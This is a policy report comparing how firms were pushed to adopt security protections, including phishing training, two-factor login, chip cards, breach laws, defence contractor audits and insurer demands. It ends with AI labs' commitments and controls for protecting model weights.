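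Staff can also help by reporting phishing, even if some colleagues click. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that employees' reports worked well as a detection system and created little extra work for the company. At the financial technology company, there were 17 cases where the fake email was both reported and clicked, and in about half of them the first report came before the first click. The median report came 21 minutes after the email went out, so the security team would need to act quickly, probably with automatic tools. Training didn't significantly increase reporting there.

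### Better prompts

Persuading someone to turn on a protection once should be easier than making them watchful all the time. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing security sensitivity with social proof*, randomly showed 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three security features. The most effective announcement told people how many of their friends used the features, and 37 percent more viewers explored them than with an announcement that didn't mention friends. More people turned the features on as a result. But mentioning friends didn't make the features more appealing, since the same share of those who explored them turned them on whichever kind of announcement they had seen.

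Friends' use of a protection can also discourage people from adopting it. In earlier observational research on Facebook, described in the essay *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, most people were less likely to use login codes if some of their friends did. The effect reversed only when many of their friends used them. Advertising a protection's users may backfire if the first users are considered paranoid, as activists who encrypted everything were by some of their colleagues.

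Golla, Ho and colleagues tested prompts asking Facebook users to turn on a second login factor (*Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, 2021). Their experiments averaged about 622,000 people each. The table shows the change in the share of people who clicked to turn on the second factor.

| Change to the prompt | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they can protect themselves against hacking | 33% |
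| Explain when Facebook will ask for a code | 28% |
| Add the user's first name | 26.5% |
| Cover the screen until the user responds | More than 20% |
| Add a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button | More than 10% |

Promising that setup would take only a few minutes made no measurable difference, and nor did telling users that their security was Facebook's responsibility.

These increases look large because only about 1 percent of people clicked the plainest prompt. Combining the two best wordings would raise that to roughly 1.7 percent, and some of those people would give up before finishing. A better prompt is still worthwhile for a company with billions of users, since changing it takes almost no effort, but an AI lab with a few thousand employees would gain very little from it.

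### Turning protection on for everyone

By 2018 Google had offered a second factor for years, but fewer than one in ten account holders used it. In 2021 the company began turning it on for people who hadn't asked. Mardini and Kim (2021), in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, announced that Google would enrol another 150 million users by the end of the year and require 2 million YouTube creators to use it. For many people the extra step was a tap on their phone.

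Google met the target. Prompts as effective as Facebook's best would have had to reach billions of people to enrol that many.

The effect on security is less certain. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported a 50 percent decrease in compromised accounts "among those users", which sounds like a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment. SC Magazine took it to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. Google published no method. It enrolled only accounts that already had backup ways to log in, such as a phone number, and people who had set those up may have been more careful than others. That difference would matter a great deal if Google was comparing them with everyone else.

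Microsoft made a similar change for organisations that use its online services. From 2019 it gave new customers "security defaults" that require staff to register for a second factor, and in 2022 it began extending them to existing customers that had never changed their settings. Microsoft said at the time that organisations with the defaults had 80 percent fewer compromises than its customers overall. The defaults also block older login methods that don't support a second factor, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of the second factor alone. The organisations differed in other ways too, since large companies often configure their own rules.

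Microsoft has also claimed, according to Golla and colleagues, that a second factor can prevent 99.9 percent of account hacks. The figures of 50, 80 and 99.9 percent probably differ more because of what each company compared than because of the quality of its technology. Google, for example, already challenged suspicious logins on ordinary accounts, so the new step would have had fewer hacks left to prevent. All the figures suggest that a second factor helps, and stolen passwords are clearly less useful when they aren't enough to log in. But none of these percentages is a sound basis for estimating how much safer an AI lab would be.

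### Refusing service to people who don't comply

People can opt out of a default, so GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, turned to compulsion. In 2022 it said that about 16.5 percent of its active users had a second factor, and announced that everyone who contributed code would need one by the end of 2023. It introduced the rule group by group, giving people 45 days' notice and the option to delay for a week after the deadline. Anyone who still hadn't complied lost access until they did. GitHub later reported that 95 percent of the contributors it had required to turn on a second factor in 2023 had done so.

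The two percentages cover different groups of people, but the change is far too large for that to explain. GitHub's reports are better evidence of adoption than of safety, because they don't show how many account thefts the rule prevented. GitHub also accepted codes that people type in, which a fake website can capture. In September 2025 an attacker used this method on the maintainer of several very popular packages on npm, a code library that GitHub owns, and published malicious versions from the maintainer's account. GitHub then announced plans to phase out typed codes on npm in favour of methods that resist phishing. Designers of a requirement have to set its minimum carefully, because people will do the least it accepts.

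Compulsion also takes up users' time. Golla and colleagues review what happened at several American universities that required a second factor. At Carnegie Mellon, people found the system annoying but fairly easy to use. A year after Brigham Young University began requiring it, half of those surveyed had been locked out at least once. Judging by login records from the University of Illinois and Berkeley, the average user spent tens of minutes a year on the extra step, and about one in twenty attempts failed. That is a small burden compared with Herley's daily minute of checking web addresses, and a second factor prevents a far wider range of attacks.

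Google and Yahoo used the same kind of power over other companies. Email has long let senders put someone else's address on a message. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving server check whether a message comes from the organisation it names. All three were more than ten years old by February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Senders who ignored it risked having their mail rejected or treated as spam.

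Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 265 billion. Marketing companies that had put off authenticating their mail for years did it once their mail might not arrive. The risk of non-delivery corrected the externality that had held the standards back, which was that forged email mostly harms its recipients and the organisation whose name the forger uses.

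The rule also allowed symbolic adoption. Under DMARC, an organisation publishes an instruction for how other mail servers should handle messages that fail the check. Google and Yahoo accept an instruction to do nothing, so a company can follow the rule while still letting other mail providers deliver forgeries of its address.

### How the web became encrypted

Encrypted web browsing is the largest success among these cases. A site that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic with each visitor, so other people on the same network can't read or alter it. The site needs a certificate proving that it controls its web address. Owners used to have to buy one, install it and remember to renew it. In late 2015 about 40 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The share rose from 46 percent to 67 percent during 2017 and reached 81 percent by early 2020.

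Several things happened over those years:

- In August 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results.
- In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, opened to the public. It gives out free certificates, and software on the website's server can request and renew them automatically.
- In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser started marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.
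- Hosting companies began turning on encryption for all their customers at once, and browser makers offered a faster version of the web's basic protocol only to encrypted sites.

Nobody randomly assigned websites to get a warning or a free certificate, so we can't tell from the overall trend how much each contributed. The changes also depended on one another, since a browser maker could hardly have labelled most of the web insecure while small sites still had to pay for certificates. Free certificates would also have interested fewer owners if visitors had never noticed when a site lacked one. The share of page loads is a poor measure of how many owners decided to switch, because a few huge sites account for much of the traffic.

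Unlike visitors, website owners did have to act, but the task had become cheap and largely automatic, and delaying it had begun to hurt them. An AI lab could treat its research teams similarly, for instance by offering a ready-to-use secure computing system and then gradually restricting what people can do outside it.

### Google's hardware keys

The closest precedent for what an AI lab would have to do is Google's change to how its own staff log in. Employees had been using passwords and one-time codes from an app, a small device or a text message. In early 2017 Google began requiring hardware security keys instead of codes. Golla and colleagues note that by mid-2018 the company had more than 85,000 employees and reported no successful phishing attacks against them since the change.

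That record depends on Google's own detection, and Google didn't publish how often attackers had succeeded before. The keys' design is a stronger reason to trust them, because it protects even an employee who falls for a fake page. In the hospital trial, by contrast, protection depended on thousands of people making the right decision every month. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more for their money from hardware keys, or from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, than from training.

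A series of phishing attacks in 2022 came close to a test of hardware keys. One group targeted many companies with text messages that led to fake login pages. Rozema and Davis cite a count of 9,931 compromised accounts at more than 130 organisations in campaigns linked to the group. At Twilio, a communications company, employees gave away their logins and the attackers reached customer data. At Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, three employees also entered their passwords, but every employee had a hardware key and the attackers couldn't get in. The two companies differed in other ways, but employees at both made the mistake that hardware keys are meant to make harmless.

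Google's employees also gained from the change. In 2016 the company's engineers reported that logging in with a key took roughly a third as long as with a code. They recorded no failed logins with keys, while about 3 percent of logins with codes failed. But in studies that Golla and colleagues describe, members of the public struggled to set keys up, worried about losing them and didn't see their advantage over a good password. Google could avoid much of this by buying the keys, helping staff set them up and providing spares. For a lab with 1,000 employees, two keys each would cost $100,000 even at $50 a key.

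Google's adoption of security keys is good evidence that a technology company can impose a control on tens of thousands of skilled, impatient people, but weaker evidence that a lab will impose controls that slow its researchers down. Google replaced a tedious login step with a quicker one, whereas two-party authorization adds a wait. Keys also don't stop an employee who logs in properly from copying files they shouldn't.

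### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these interventions by how well the evidence isolates their effect, starting with the randomized trials. The remaining evidence is mostly before-and-after figures or simple comparisons published by the companies themselves.

| Intervention | Type of evidence | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Better wording of prompts | Randomized, hundreds of thousands of people per experiment (Golla and colleagues) | 28–33% more clicks, from a base of about 1% |
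| Embedded phishing training | Randomized, 19,789 employees (Ho and colleagues); mixed results elsewhere | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Telling people how many friends use a feature | Randomized, 50,000 people (Das, Kramer and colleagues) | 37% more people explored the features |
| Hardware keys for staff | Company's own record, plus a clear mechanism and the 2022 attack | No known successful phishing at Google by mid-2018 |
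| GitHub's requirement | Company's own before-and-after figures | 95% of those required had adopted; effect on thefts unknown |
| Rules for bulk email senders | Company's own before-and-after figures | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages |
| Free certificates, warnings and search ranking | Browser data over time, several overlapping causes | Encrypted page loads rose from about 40% to 81% |
| Microsoft's security defaults | Company's comparison of different customers | 80% fewer compromises |
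| Google's automatic enrolment | Company's figure, comparison unclear | 50% fewer compromised accounts |

The best-tested interventions had small effects, and the evidence for the largest effects is weaker. The weaker evidence matters less for adoption, where a before-and-after figure can be convincing by itself. A control group isn't needed to explain why 150 million people had a second factor after Google turned it on for them, or why programmers complied when GitHub would otherwise have locked them out. The effect of these measures on account theft is much harder to judge, because attackers change their methods and careful users differ from careless ones.

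Companies could fill this gap with little extra work. Google had to enrol its 150 million users in batches anyway, so it could have randomly chosen which eligible accounts went first and published the difference in thefts between earlier and later batches. An AI lab that introduces a new access rule team by team could also randomise the order of the teams, then measure how much time the rule takes up and how often people get around it.

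## Do laws, audits, liability and public blame make firms adopt protections?

GitHub could lock out programmers who ignored its login rule, and Google could reject a company's email. Few outsiders have that kind of power over how a company protects its own systems. Legislators, customers, insurers and investigators have tried to gain it, mostly by making companies reveal their failures, pay for them or prove that they meet a standard.

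### Telling people about a breach

California passed the first US breach-notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected. Legislators hoped that those people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to notify anyone. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) explain in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* that the hoped-for improvement in security depends mainly on companies' fear of losing customers.

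Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* States passed disclosure laws at different times, so they compared changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that hadn't. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent. The method can't separate the effect of better security at companies from the effect of quicker action by the people they notified.

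Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, used the Internet Archive's records to see which version of web server software 213,810 companies were running. Old versions contain known flaws, and companies that used them were more likely to suffer a breach. After California's breach disclosure law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been. By one estimate, the gain was about ten days on average and about a month for the most popular websites. The true effect may be larger, because the law also applied to companies elsewhere that had Californian customers.

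Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019. They found an early drop in identity theft, like the one in the 2011 study, but it disappeared over the full period. Their breach counts may miss a real improvement because companies report more breaches once a law requires it, a problem Romanosky and colleagues had warned about.

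Some other researchers, however, found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms became more likely to increase security spending. The studies conflict too much to settle whether the laws prevent breaches, but the one direct measurement of upkeep shows a change of days or weeks.

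A small effect would be unsurprising, since the laws let companies decide what to improve and failure often cost them little. Romanosky and colleagues note that Arizona and Arkansas capped civil penalties at $10,000. They also cite earlier research in which a company's share price fell by 0.6 percent on the day it disclosed a breach and soon recovered.

The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared the provisions of these laws. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well as customers cut reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, according to a summary published by Public Citizen, a US consumer group. Basic disclosure requirements and a right to sue had little effect. A regulator who sees notices from many companies can investigate the careless ones, whereas a customer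 who receives one may have no practical way to respond.

### An exemption for encrypting data

Many states tried to steer companies towards encryption by not requiring them to notify anyone if the data they lost was encrypted. Some of these exemptions applied even if the thief also had the key.

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) studied encryption that hospitals had adopted because of a law. They followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In states that introduced a blanket exemption from breach notification for encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption software rose from 38 to 52 percent. In states whose laws had no such exemption, it rose only from 50 to 54 percent. The exemption probably caused the difference, because it brought no extra increase in states whose notification laws didn't cover hospitals.

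Miller and Tucker estimated that adopting encryption raised a hospital's yearly chance of a publicised data loss by about 1.5 percentage points, when the average chance was 1.9 percent. The increase came from lost equipment and from fraud by insiders. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff took less care of laptops they believed were safe, and that managers gave less thought to who could read the data. At one Detroit hospital, a thief took a nurse's laptop holding the records of 28,400 patients. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

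Miller and Tucker could only speculate about why losses rose. They also counted publicised losses rather than harm, and a thief who gets an encrypted laptop without the key may learn nothing. Their survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so one that encrypted a few computers counted the same as one that encrypted everything. The study is therefore a poor test of thorough encryption, but it is a good example of what can happen when a law rewards a purchase. Hospitals had an incentive to own the software, but the exemption didn't require them to manage keys well or control insiders, which left plenty of room for symbolic adoption.

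### Sending shops the bill for card fraud

Chip cards produce a new code for every payment, which makes them very hard to counterfeit. A magnetic stripe's data never changes, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. European countries began switching to chips in the early 2000s, while American shops kept swiping magnetic stripes. The bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit fraud, but the shop had to pay for the new card reader.

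In October 2015, American card networks changed who paid for some counterfeit card fraud. If someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the shop's side now bore the loss. If the shop had a reader, or the card had never had a chip, the bank that issued the card still paid. Nobody had to inspect shops to enforce the rule. As *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes, when a customer reported a payment they hadn't made, the bank reversed it and the money came out of the shop's account.

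In the first year, merchants' fraud losses on in-person signature-based payments rose sixfold as a share of sales. Merchants lost more than $9 to fraud on every $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales and about two cents on every $10,000 of chip sales. The gap shows how strong the incentive to adopt chips was, but it doesn't measure how well chips prevent fraud, because most of it comes from the change in who paid for fraud.

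Shops responded quickly. According to Visa (2019), the number of places accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments made by chip rose from under 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022.

Petrol stations allow a comparison within the same business, because the new rule applied to the till in 2015 but the card networks gave pumps more time. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV at the Pump* reports, in figures covering 2017 and 2018, that 84 percent of payments inside stations used chips, compared with 6 percent at the pump. Over a year, counterfeit fraud fell by 46 percent inside the stations that had upgraded and rose by 36 percent at the pumps.

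Besides the difference in liability, a pump costs far more to convert than a till. The original 2017 deadline for pumps slipped to October 2020 and then to April 2021. Fortune (2020) put the industry's bill at more than $3.9 billion and reported a shortage of technicians and equipment. In a 2019 survey, almost 70 percent of convenience-store owners hadn't upgraded any of their pumps. Payments Dive reported that, as the final deadline approached, about 48 percent of merchants in another survey expected to have chip readers on all their pumps in time. American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* points out that replacing the pumps could cost more than the fraud. Station owners were making the calculation that Gordon and Loeb describe, and for some of them it made sense to pay for the fraud instead of the upgrade.

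The effect on fraud is less clear than the effect on adoption. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 62 percent across all US merchants by March 2019, and by 87 percent at those that had fully upgraded. The Kansas City Fed's estimates for debit cards are less encouraging. On the networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person sales in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, it fell from $9.00 to $6.60 by 2017, then rose to $9.10. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was about ten cents per $10,000.

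Visa's figures and the Fed's cover different cards and years, and the Fed had to estimate how much spending took place in person. But the later rise has a plausible cause. American cards kept their magnetic stripes after the rule made shops buy chip readers, and the readers still accepted the stripe when a chip failed. Criminals copied stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips. Fraud with lost and stolen cards also nearly tripled on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, where customers often didn't need a PIN.

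### When contractors grade themselves

As a customer, the US government can require security measures in its defence contracts. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle the Defense Department's sensitive unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, including multi-factor authentication and limits on access. At first, the department relied largely on contractors to vouch for their own compliance.

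In 2019 the department's inspector general visited nine contractors and found missing multi-factor authentication, weak passwords and known flaws that nobody had fixed. The department's contracting offices had no routine way of checking for such problems. Nine companies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but all nine had accepted contracts that required the controls.

From late 2020, many contractors had to submit a score on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and Air Force, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142 and found that the company had fully implemented only 22 percent of the controls. MORSECORP didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Probably few contractors were this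 far off, but the scoring system had no way to catch the error without an outsider.

The department had been working since 2019 on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme to inspect contractors' security instead of taking it on trust. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and still relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have made certification by an outside assessor a normal condition of winning many contracts that involved sensitive information.

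On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. Officials also set up a task force to reform the scheme (Clark Hill, *DoW Suspends the Nov 10, 2026 CMMC Phase 2 Deadline*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird said the department's own assessors would still examine selected companies, while the rest would keep assessing themselves. The SBA (2026), the government agency that represents small businesses, welcomed the decision and said the scheme had placed costly burdens on small contractors.

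The department would have had trouble enforcing the deadline, because a government can hardly exclude almost all of its suppliers at once. About six months before the deadline, only 1,042 of roughly 76,600 companies that needed the certificate (1.4 percent) had one, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. Infonaligy, which sells IT services to such companies, blamed a shortage of assessors as well as slow preparation, so we can't infer from this figure how many were secure. The card networks had also found with petrol pumps that a deadline becomes less believable as more companies wait.

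Some contractors kept working towards CMMC certification after Phase 2 was paused. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors surveyed already had the certificate or were still working towards it, and had largely left their security budgets unchanged. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, so it probably reached contractors who took the scheme seriously. Two other industry surveys suggest that self-assessment is still unreliable. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that contractors had become more confident that they complied but less able to show it.

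### Passing the card industry's test, then slipping

Companies that handle payment cards have faced outside assessment for much longer. The card networks published a joint security standard in 2004 and enforce it through the banks that process merchants' payments. Large merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. A merchant that fails can be fined and, in principle, barred from taking cards.

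The US telecoms company Verizon, which sells these assessments, has published the share of companies that still met every requirement when its assessors returned after an earlier pass. That share rose from 11.1 percent in 2012 to 55.4 percent in 2016, then fell to 27.9 percent in 2019 and rose to 43.4 percent in 2020.

These figures come from a changing group of Verizon's customers, and the standard changed over the period. The test is also strict, because a company that misses one requirement fails, and most of those that failed missed only a small share of the requirements. Even so, in almost every year about half or more of the companies had let something lapse. Companies can prepare for an assessment when they know its date, and relax afterwards.

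Passing a card security audit doesn't guarantee much, even on the day of the audit. The American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within about three months hackers had stolen the details of 40 million cards from its tills. Verizon has said that none of the companies whose card breaches it investigated was fully compliant at the time. This may mean the standard works when companies follow it, but investigators who know a company has been hacked look much harder for a missing control than an assessor paid by the company does.

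### A date for every flaw

Software makers publish thousands of security fixes a year, and most organisations install them late. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw by a stated date, usually two or three weeks after listing. It collects data from the agencies' networks to check whether they comply.

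Private companies can read the same list but don't have to follow it, so comparing them with the agencies gives some idea of what an order adds to good information. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning their internet-facing systems, reported in 2024 that organisations in general missed CISA's deadlines for about 60 percent of the listed flaws they had. It also found that federal agencies were about 60 percent more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines, which suggests that agencies fixed roughly two-thirds of their flaws on time.

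The list seems to have helped companies too. The median organisation in Bitsight's data took 174 days to fix a listed flaw, compared with 621 days for one that wasn't listed. Some of that gap must exist because attackers are already using the listed flaws, which would give companies more reason to hurry even without the list.

Bitsight couldn't see inside networks, and federal agencies already had orders to patch serious flaws quickly, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the 2021 directive. It is still notable because CISA can't fine another agency. An agency that misses a deadline has to explain itself to CISA and possibly to the White House or Congress. The insider-threat rules of 2011 also bound federal agencies but were vaguer, and some agencies took many years to comply. With a listed flaw, an agency knows exactly what to install, on which machines and by when, and CISA can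 see whether it has.

### Insurers and the second login factor

Insurers had little influence on security in 2006, when Anderson and Moore described the cyber-insurance market as underdeveloped. GAO reported that the share of one large broker's clients with coverage rose from 26 percent in 2016 to 47 percent in 2020. Then a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, made cyber-insurance unprofitable for some insurers. They raised prices sharply and began refusing customers who didn't use multi-factor authentication.

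Insurers probably sped up the adoption of protections, but surveys of insured companies can't show by how much. In a 2022 survey by the security firm Sophos, 97 percent of organisations with cyber-insurance said they had made changes to get better terms, and 64 percent said they had bought new technology or services. Sophos sells such products, and the survey didn't measure how many more logins had a second factor. Ransomware was also frightening uninsured companies at the time, and Microsoft was turning on a second factor for many of its customers, so some of the changes might have happened without pressure from insurers.

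Insurers also relied on what applicants told them. In 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote access. According to Travelers, it used it only for the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy, which protected the insurer's money. But Travelers had checked the answer only after the attack, too late to protect the manufacturer.

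Partial use of multi-factor authentication seems to help little. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their later claims and found a clear benefit only where a company used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and important data. An insurer that asks only "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" therefore won't learn whether a company uses it widely enough to help.

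Insurers' power to demand protections also depends on how much competition they face. Prices started falling in 2023 as more insurers competed for business. In a market like that, a customer who dislikes one insurer's demands can look for a less strict insurer.

### Microsoft after a public rebuke

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge logins. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had written its own alert.

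In an April 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up by the US government to investigate major incidents, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had not yet built a system to do it automatically. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key, and it had left an incorrect explanation on its website for months after realising it was wrong.

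The board couldn't fine Microsoft or order it to change anything. But the US government was a major customer, and Congress called the company's president, Brad Smith, to testify. Microsoft now expanded the security programme it had begun the previous November. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security when it conflicted with another priority. By September 2024 the company said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the programme.

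Smith told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. That is a small share of their pay. For the year ending June 2024, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and received about half of what he was due. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, to $79 million, because most of it was in shares.

Microsoft has since reported that it deleted 5.75 million inactive customer environments, any of which could have given an attacker a way in. It also reported that 92 percent of employees' accounts used phishing-resistant logins by April 2025, and more than 99 percent did later that year. These figures are useful because they measure how widely the company has applied known controls, but they are Microsoft's own, and it chose which ones to publish.

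Outside evidence is patchy and doesn't measure the programme as a whole. In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fixes proved incomplete. The victims reportedly included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. That month the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema told Microsoft about a flaw in its login service that could have let him take control of almost any customer's environment. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. The news organisation ProPublica also revealed that month that engineers in China were helping to maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to follow their work. Microsoft ended the arrangement.

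A company as large as Microsoft will always have flaws, and some of these were in old code the programme hadn't yet reached. These flaws show that serious weaknesses remained, but not whether there were fewer than before. The board would have been well placed to find out, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025.

### A specific demand, a check and a cost

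The cases where behaviour changed most tend to share three features: the organisation knew exactly what it had to do, someone else could tell whether it had done it, and failing was expensive or at least embarrassing.

| Pressure | Specific demand | Outside check | Cost of failing | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach-notification laws | Only to notify | Weak | Usually small | Slightly newer software; disputed effect on breaches |
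| Encryption exemption | Encrypt data | Little | Having to notify | More encryption, no fewer losses |
| Card liability, shops | Install a chip reader | Every disputed payment | The fraud itself | Nearly all switched |
| Card liability, pumps | Same | Same | Often less than a new pump | Years of delay |
| Defence self-assessment | 110 requirements | Rare | Rare but large | Large gaps where auditors looked |
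| Payment-card standard | Detailed list | Yearly for large merchants | Fines | Many pass, then lapse |
| Federal patching order | Named flaw and date | Continuous | Official scrutiny | Deadlines met more often than elsewhere |
| Insurers' demands | Second login factor | Often only after a claim | Refusal or a cancelled policy | Probably faster adoption |
| Criticism of Microsoft | 25 recommendations, some broad | Ended in January 2025 | Reputation, some pay | Large programme, results mostly self-reported |

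These comparisons can't show how much each feature matters, because nobody varied the features one at a time. The pairs that share most features are the most informative. Tills and fuel pumps came under the same kind of rule, but complying cost much more at the pumps. Federal agencies and private companies could see the same list of flaws, but only the agencies had to act on it.

Organisations also do little beyond what is demanded of them. Hospitals bought encryption without securing the keys, shops installed chip readers that still accepted the magnetic stripe, and International Control Services required a second authentication factor at only one point of entry. Each roughly met the literal demand but left another way in. How often someone checks also seems to matter. CISA watches for listed flaws continuously, while a card assessor is absent for most of the year.

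Liability was easier to enforce for card fraud than for most security problems, because the customer noticed the theft, the bank traced it to a particular shop, and the bill arrived soon afterwards. A copied file may leave no such trail, as the CIA found with its hacking tools. Making an AI lab pay for stolen model weights would therefore do little if nobody discovers the theft, so an outsider would have to inspect the lab's controls before any theft.

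## What have AI labs promised, and what have they put in place?

Theft of a model may leave no trace, so outsiders must judge a lab mainly by what it says about its controls. The leading companies made their first joint promise about model weights in 2023. Since then, some have published policies and lists of controls, which vary widely in detail.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The companies agreed to give access only to people whose jobs required it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI never signed, but it and 15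 other companies made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

The White House set no measurable standard for these commitments and created no way to check whether companies met them. Their scope was also loose. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. Three of the questions concerned model weights: whether the company had shown that it secured them, that it ran an insider threat programme, and that it let only relevant staff access them.

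The 16 companies averaged 17 percent on those three questions, or eight of 48 possible points, compared with 52 percent across all the commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, about half of the 15 available to them. The other 11 companies scored zero.

Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, although it ranked among the top six companies overall. It was publishing the weights of its main models and so had less to protect, but the commitment still covered models before their release. Some of the other companies that scored zero did little model training of their own, and Wang and colleagues thought the commitment suited them poorly.

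### Why silence is weak evidence

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of a control, but the company may still have had it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that one didn't concern weights. The researchers also left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company may have a good reason not to disclose how it detects insider threats, since its own staff would read the description.

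Both careful and careless companies can therefore be silent about their security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies protect their model weights well, and that 60 percent of those companies and 90 percent of the others publish nothing about how they do it. A company's silence then lowers the chance that it is well protected only from 50 percent to 40 percent.

Still, secrecy is a poor reason for labs to disclose nothing. RAND's list of recommended controls has been public since 2024, and a lab reveals little by confirming that it uses hardware keys or requires a second approval. Wang and colleagues thought companies could probably disclose more without harming their interests. They suggested that future commitments include a public report after six months, which would also help show whether a company had changed anything because of its promise.

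### What Anthropic introduced in May 2025

Anthropic has since described its controls in some detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases a model's protections on the harm it could do. The policy called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

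The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls:

- An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically.
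- Company devices run only approved software.
- Some changes to the code that guards the weights need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically.
- Egress limits apply to the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic called the egress limits preliminary and more experimental than the rest. It expected that "over time" they would become tight enough to make it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. Setting the limits had already helped the company, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

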